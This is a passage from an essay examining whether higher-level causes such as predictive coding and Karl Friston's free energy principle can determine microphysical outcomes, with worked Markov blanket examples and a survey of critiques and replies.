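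Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, describes the same insensitivity as conditional irrelevance. Once we fix what the runner hears, further changes to the realiser make no difference to whether she runs. Woodward also mentions Markus Eronen's doubt that talk of levels makes clear sense. The argument needs only a coarse variable and the finer ones that realise it, not a strict hierarchy like Ellis's.

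Michael Baumgartner found a problem in the original theory, which required a manipulation of X to affect Y only through X. Nobody can change what the runner hears without changing her brain, and the change in her brain affects her muscles. So no manipulation of M would meet the requirement. Baumgartner names several philosophers who had used interventionism to answer the exclusion argument, and the problem seemed to leave them without an answer.

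Woodward responds in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) and again in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) by dropping the requirement for variables that supervene on others. An intervention on the higher-level variable then changes its realiser at the same time. *Higher-Level, Downward and Specific Causation* reports Baumgartner's further objection that this makes it impossible to find evidence for downward causation. Every experiment that changes M also changes P, so the results always fit the hypothesis that P alone causes the effect. The paper suggests finer distinctions instead, such as whether a causal relation is stable and whether the cause is specific enough for the effect.

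Experiments can provide evidence for those distinctions. One can vary the sound of the gun slightly, or compare many runners with different brains, and see whether they all start when they hear it. If they do, that would support the claim that hearing the gun is the variable that matters. But no experiment of this kind could show that M pushes the ions in some way that P does not.

The interventionist answer therefore leaves closure intact. It gives no reason to think that two microscopically identical runners could have different chances of starting, because a higher-level cause never acts without a change in the microphysics. Rovelli can accept nearly all of this. He says that smoking causes cancer because many of the microphysical states that count as smoking evolve into states that count as cancer, while otherwise similar states without smoking do not. Ellis is right that the shot causes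 ions to move in the runner's muscles, and that hearing it can explain her start better than a list of her particles. This gives the higher level causal autonomy in the mild sense, but it does not show that the higher level determines anything that microphysics leaves open.

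## The free energy principle

Ellis names two organising principles for the brain, predictive coding and the free energy principle, and suggests that "these principles reach down to determine micro level outcomes". The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. According to the principle, the inside of any such thing that persists and has the right kind of boundary behaves as if it were estimating the state of the world outside. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) derives this mathematically from assumed equations of motion, which makes it an odd candidate for a principle that does not follow from lower-level laws.

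### Free energy in physics and in statistics

In thermodynamics, the free energy of a system at a fixed temperature is U − TS, where U is its energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Free energy is measured in joules and limits how much work the system can do. A system left alone loses free energy until it reaches equilibrium. An organism at equilibrium is dead, so living things have to keep their thermodynamic free energy up by eating or absorbing light.

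Friston's principle is about *variational* free energy, which comes from statistics. Suppose someone wants to infer a hidden cause η from an observation b. Bayes' rule gives the answer as a probability distribution, p(η | b), but calculating it may require a sum over every possible cause. A common shortcut is to choose a simpler distribution q and adjust it until it makes this quantity as small as possible:

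F = −log p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

The first term is the *surprisal* of the observation. It is about 0.7 for an event with a probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the correct answer. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprisal.

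F can be written as an average "energy", −log p(η, b), minus the entropy of q. This form resembles the thermodynamic free energy U − TS, which explains the name, and it allows F to be calculated without knowing p(η | b). But Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, call their use of physical concepts like energy purely metaphorical. The mathematics also applies to equations that do not conserve energy.

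Predictive coding is a hypothesis about how the brain works. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard simulated a visual system in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends back only the prediction error. After the model was trained on photographs of natural scenes, some of its error-signalling units behaved like a known type of visual cortex cell that responds strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. In the model this happens because the longer line is easier to predict. In Ellis's summary, the thalamus compares predictions with sensory input and alerts the cortex if the error is large enough, for instance when a ball smashes a window.

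Millidge and colleagues call predictive coding a *process theory*, which turns the abstract principle into a definite procedure by specifying a model and a way to update it. Experiments showing that the brain does not use predictive coding would not refute the free energy principle.

### From random motion to an estimate

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, derive a version of the principle for systems whose long-run statistics follow a bell curve. Let x stand for all the variables of an organism and its surroundings together. They change according to

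dx/dt = f(x) + noise

where f is the average drift from each state. The derivation assumes that the system has reached a stationary distribution p(x), so that x keeps changing but the probability of each state does not. If the noise has the same strength everywhere, one can usually write the drift in terms of the surprisal I(x) = −log p(x):

f(x) = −Γ∇I(x) + Q∇I(x)

Here Γ measures the strength of the noise. The first term pulls the system towards more probable states and exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The second term moves the system around among states of equal probability, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. Millidge and colleagues compare this circulating flow to stirring coffee after the cream has mixed in evenly. The mixture stays the same, but the liquid moves in a definite direction. Living things need such flows, because a system without them is at equilibrium.

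The next step divides x into external variables η, internal variables μ and a boundary b between them. For a bacterium, these could be its surroundings, its contents and its membrane. The boundary is a *Markov blanket* if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Given the state of the boundary, the inside provides no further information about the outside. This has the same form as conditional irrelevance in the kettle example.

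A system with one variable of each kind is enough to show the rest of the derivation:

dη/dt = −(η − b/2) + noise

db/dt = −(b − η/2 − μ/2) + noise

dμ/dt = −(μ − b/2) + noise

If the three noises are independent and have unit strength, the stationary distribution is a bell curve around zero. Its inverse covariance matrix, which holds the coefficients in the exponent of the curve, has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). (Da Costa and colleagues use the same matrix with 1 in place of −1.) Written out, the probability is proportional to

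exp(−η² − b² − μ² + ηb + bμ)

The zeros in the corners of the matrix mean that no term contains the product ημ. One can therefore rearrange the expression into separate factors for η and μ:

exp(−(η − b/2)²) × exp(−(μ − b/2)²) × exp(−b²/2)

Given b, the external variable η and the internal variable μ each have a mean of b/2 and a variance of ½, and their covariance is zero, so b is a Markov blanket. If b is 1, for example, η and μ vary around 0.5 independently of each other. When b is unknown, they have a correlation of 1/3, because both tend to follow b.

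The average internal state therefore tracks the best estimate of the external state. The two averages are equal in the example, but in general there only has to be a rule σ that converts the average internal state into the average external state. Such a rule exists if any two boundary states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state.

Finally, one treats each internal state as if it encoded a belief about the outside. Let q be a bell curve for η with a mean of μ and a variance of ½. The free energy, which now includes the surprisal of the internal variable as well as that of the blanket, is

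F(b, μ) = −log p(b, μ) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

In the example, F is 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2, plus a constant. For any b, F is smallest when μ = b/2, where the belief equals the correct distribution p(η | b). The internal variable drifts towards this point, so its average behaviour looks like Bayesian inference.

In larger systems, the blanket divides into *sensory* variables, which the internal variables do not affect directly, and *active* variables, which the external variables do not affect directly. The active variables can also lower F, by returning the boundary towards its usual state. Friston calls this active inference. Da Costa and colleagues point out that it resembles the feedback control that engineers use in devices such as thermostats, and regard it as a simple form of homeostasis.

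In this example, only the average internal state for a given b is a good estimate of η. At any moment, μ is b/2 plus a random fluctuation. Using the actual value of μ to estimate η gives a mean squared error of 1, compared with 0.75 for always guessing zero and 0.5 for using b/2. The belief that the principle attributes to an individual internal state is therefore less accurate than a guess made without any information.

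### Boundaries that do not screen

It may seem obvious that b will be a Markov blanket if the inside and the outside affect each other only through b. This is false if there are circulating flows. Change the example so that b influences the other two variables but they no longer influence it:

db/dt = −b + noise

dη/dt = −η + cb + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + cb + noise

There is still no direct link between η and μ. But given b, their correlation is now c²/(4 + c²), which is about 0.06 for c = ½, 0.2 for c = 1 and 0.5 for c = 2. They are correlated because both respond to b with a delay. If b was high a moment ago, both may still be high, and the present value of b does not fully reveal its earlier value.

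A Markov blanket can also exist when the internal and external variables are directly coupled. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which circulating flow links the inside and the outside. Adding the same flow to the original three equations gives dη/dt = −η + 1.5b − 2μ + noise, so the internal variable acts directly and strongly on the external one. But the stationary distribution does not change, so b remains a Markov blanket.

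In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai criticised early versions of the theory on the basis of this gap between coupling and statistics. Friston's 2013 paper had defined the blanket by which variables influence which, while later work defined it by conditional independence. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has an external, a sensory, an active and an internal variable. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, yet they have a correlation of about 0.15 even when the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket, are known.

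Biehl and colleagues also found a mistake in the central lemma of the 2013 paper, which says that the internal and active variables move down the slope of F exactly as they move down the slope of surprisal. This is true only if the divergence term has no slope. In the three-variable example, the divergence is (μ − b/2)², which has a slope. It could stay constant as μ changes only if the average of the belief were the same for every μ, and such a belief would not track anything. Biehl and colleagues also give general counterexamples. They accept that newer versions, which attach the belief to the *average* internal state for a given b, avoid this problem. But that average depends only on the blanket, so they question whether the internal variables still hold the belief.

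Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that the principle applies only when a blanket emerges from sparse coupling, meaning that no variable is influenced by all the others. They allow circulating flow within the inner pair of variables (internal and active) and within the outer pair (external and sensory), but not between the two pairs. They admit that earlier papers had not made the restriction explicit and call much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". The restriction saves the mathematics, but the principle no longer covers everything with a boundary, so one has to check whether a given organism qualifies.

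### How many systems qualify?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the conditions for a family of simple systems described by linear equations with noise and weak coupling. They expanded the inverse covariance in powers of the coupling strength. To a first approximation, a boundary with no direct links across it is always a Markov blanket. At the next order, terms appear that connect inside and outside, and these cancel only for special values of the couplings.

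Removing the circulating flows between the four groups of variables is harder still. If the noise is equal everywhere, each group must influence its neighbours exactly as they influence it. Organisms depend on many one-sided relations, such as sunlight changing the state of a retina that has almost no effect on the sun. Friston and colleagues allow circulation between external and sensory variables, which would permit this example. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it is unclear how that case connects with minimising free energy.

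Their other objection applies even to systems that meet every condition. The derivation gives a result about the *average drift* of the variables, but some papers treat it as a result about the *drift of the average*. In the three-variable example, the best estimate of η is b/2, which changes whenever b does. But the average drift of η for a given b is always zero, because η is on average already at b/2. The average drift therefore gives no information about how the best estimate will change. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated two such systems, the curves for the two quantities soon separated, even with very weak noise.

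In recent papers, the principle's defenders claim only that inference appears when one averages over many repetitions, as neuroscientists do with a brain's responses to the same sound. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critique found an ambiguity in earlier papers about how the most likely state changes, but object that it misinterprets how surprisal and free energy are related, especially their slopes and minima.

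The ambiguity matters for the question about organising principles because Ellis wants the free energy principle to explain individual events. The averaged version cannot do that, since a result about averages over repetitions can be correct without determining what a particular brain does.

### A test on chemical spots

The linear systems are much simpler than anything alive. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) looks for blankets in a system more like an organism. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface, and one, V, consumes the other, U, to make more of itself in the reaction U + 2V → 3V. For some rates of supply and decay, V gathers into round spots that grow, split in two, compete for U and die.

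Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, on which a typical spot had a radius of about 21 points. A program found the edge of each spot. The internal variable was the average concentration of V in the core, the external variable was its average concentration in a ring just outside, and the proposed blanket was the flow of both chemicals across the edge. The main data set contained 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long run. Another 2,500 runs gave similar results.

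If the flow were a blanket, the core and the ring would be independent once the flow was known. Their correlation was −0.24 before taking the flow into account and −0.19 afterwards. On a more sensitive measure, which also detects nonlinear relationships, their dependence rose rather than falling, by 73 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a unit of information).

Pearson explains the rise by noting that the diffusive flow across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Once one knows that difference, learning one concentration helps to reveal the other. The concentrations at the edge itself made a better blanket but removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

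When Pearson conditioned on a thicker boundary, a band of surrounding fluid 24 points wide (slightly more than the radius of a spot), the core became almost independent of everything beyond the band. But so did disks of the same size in places without a spot, with a band only 16 points wide. This kind of screening comes from short-range diffusion, and most of it has nothing to do with the spots as organisms.

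Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, closely matching a much cruder quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile. The rise and fall looks like a meaningful life cycle, but the equations for U and V contain no beliefs, and the free energy would be the same whether or not the spots inferred anything. Pearson also could not define an absolute rate of entropy production without a further assumption, because the reaction runs only one way in the model.

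The test is limited because it reduces each inside and outside to one average, looks at a single instant, and uses equations without noise, whereas Friston's derivation assumes noise. It does not rule out every possible blanket. But it shows that a thing can persist, keep a visible edge and reproduce even though its edge is not a Markov blanket, so we cannot infer a blanket merely from an organism's existence.

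### Organisms that change

The derivation also assumes a stationary distribution. Millidge and colleagues say that this is an axiom of the theory and clearly a special case. Organisms grow, learn, age and die, so their statistics change. For a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, a distribution covering its whole life makes both crawling and flying fairly likely, so it gives little guidance on what the caterpillar should do today. But a distribution for the caterpillar stage alone makes turning into a butterfly extremely surprising.

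The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios argued in 2021 that this mismatch with real organisms forces a choice between generality and realism. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer objected in 2022 that living things change the rules by which they develop, so no fixed set of equations describes them.

One reply is to assign probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to states. In Friston's formula for this, a path is less likely the more its motion departs from the expected drift. A caterpillar's path can then include becoming a butterfly. This approach removes the need for a stationary distribution, but the formula does not supply the expected drift, which must be specified separately.

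Another reply allows the boundary to move. In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead presented an algorithm that labels each small part of a system as belonging to an object, its boundary or its environment, and lets those labels change over time. They tested it on simple simulations, including one of a burning fuse, in which the flame keeps its identity while the burning material changes. This answers the objection that organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. The algorithm does not show that every organism has a blanket, because it looks for the division that best fits a model, and even the best fit may be poor.

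### A theorem, a method or a claim about organisms

Critics and defenders of the free energy principle often disagree because they have different versions of it in mind. Colombo and Cory Wright noted in 2018 that its supporters had called it a postulate, a law of nature, an imperative and an unfalsifiable principle. How the principle relates to microphysics depends on the version.

One version of the principle is a theorem that any system meeting the stated conditions behaves, on average, as if it were inferring its surroundings. Atoms and cells do not appear in the proof. The variables could equally be share prices, so the theorem would hold under any laws of physics. It therefore has very wide counterfactual autonomy, but so does arithmetic. Whether a particular bacterium meets the conditions depends on its molecules. If it does, its free-energy description follows from how those molecules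 move, so the description has no deductive autonomy.

The three-variable example shows this. The equations of motion determine the stationary distribution, which, with a choice of q, determines F. One can say that μ moves towards b/2, or that it moves down the slope of F at a rate equal to a quarter of the slope's steepness. Both descriptions give dμ/dt = −(μ − b/2) plus noise. F is calculated from the equations of motion, so it cannot determine anything they leave open.

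The step from real microphysics to the theorem's starting point is still missing. Neither Newton's equations nor the Schrödinger equation contains noise. Random forces appear when one leaves out fast, small-scale motion, and justifying them requires the same kind of assumptions about initial states as deriving the flow equations does. Friston treats noisy equations as a working assumption that reproduces itself at each scale, where blankets are made of smaller things with their own blankets. He adds that "one never has to specify the nature of things". He also recovers the Schrödinger equation as a special case. This ambitious attempt at unification assumes equations of the same form at every level and does not derive the higher levels from electrons and nuclei. No one has yet shown that the molecules of a living cell meet the theorem's conditions.

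The principle can also be a modelling method. A researcher writes down a model of what an animal expects, calculates the behaviour that would minimise free energy, and compares it with what the animal does. Friston and colleagues say that things get more interesting when one uses the principle this way. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that their objections do not affect such work, because it simply assumes an agent that minimises free energy. One can ask only whether the resulting models are accurate and useful, not whether the method follows from microphysics, because a method is not a law of nature.

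The philosopher Mel Andrews defended a view of this kind in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), which warns against mistaking the mathematics for a description of nature. Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) raises a related concern about idealised models throughout cognitive science. Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied to the general complaint in *On the Map–Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They argued that the principle is a model of systems that themselves look as if they were modelling their surroundings, so talk of maps does not confuse the model with the thing. This answers the charge of simple confusion, but the mathematics supports only the claim that these systems look as if they were modelling their surroundings. That claim would be equally true of the three-variable example, which nobody would credit with beliefs.

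The third version is that organisms' cells or brains actually contain mechanisms that minimise free energy. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues grew rat neurons on an array of electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that mixed two hidden signals. Over repeated sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. The researchers fitted a free-energy model to the early responses and used it to predict how the connections would later change, with some success. This is good evidence that the model describes learning in those cultures, but not that the principle applies to everything with a boundary.

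If the claim is true of some organism, it relates to microphysics in the same way as the regulation of blood sugar does. It may have considerable explanatory autonomy, but the neurons would still do the computing, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they depart from the laws governing their atoms.

Daniel Williams argued in *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022) that enthusiasm for the principle depends on switching between these versions. If the principle only redescribes anything that persists, it may be true of all organisms, but it has no important consequences for how brains work. It would have such consequences if it described a procedure that brains follow, but an organism could survive without following that procedure. Colombo and Wright had made a similar point in 2017 about dopamine. Neuroscientists have several competing accounts of what this chemical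 does in the brain, including one based on errors in predicting reward and another based on wanting. The evidence did not favour a single account, and they concluded that the free energy framework had not unified the accounts.

Defenders can reply that the principle was never meant to describe mechanisms, and that process theories such as predictive coding do so instead. Friston said in a 2018 interview that the principle cannot be falsified, any more than the principle of stationary action in mechanics can, and that one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it gives up the claim Ellis needs, that the principle affects what happens in the brain. Predictive coding could affect what happens there, but only as a process that neurons carry out.
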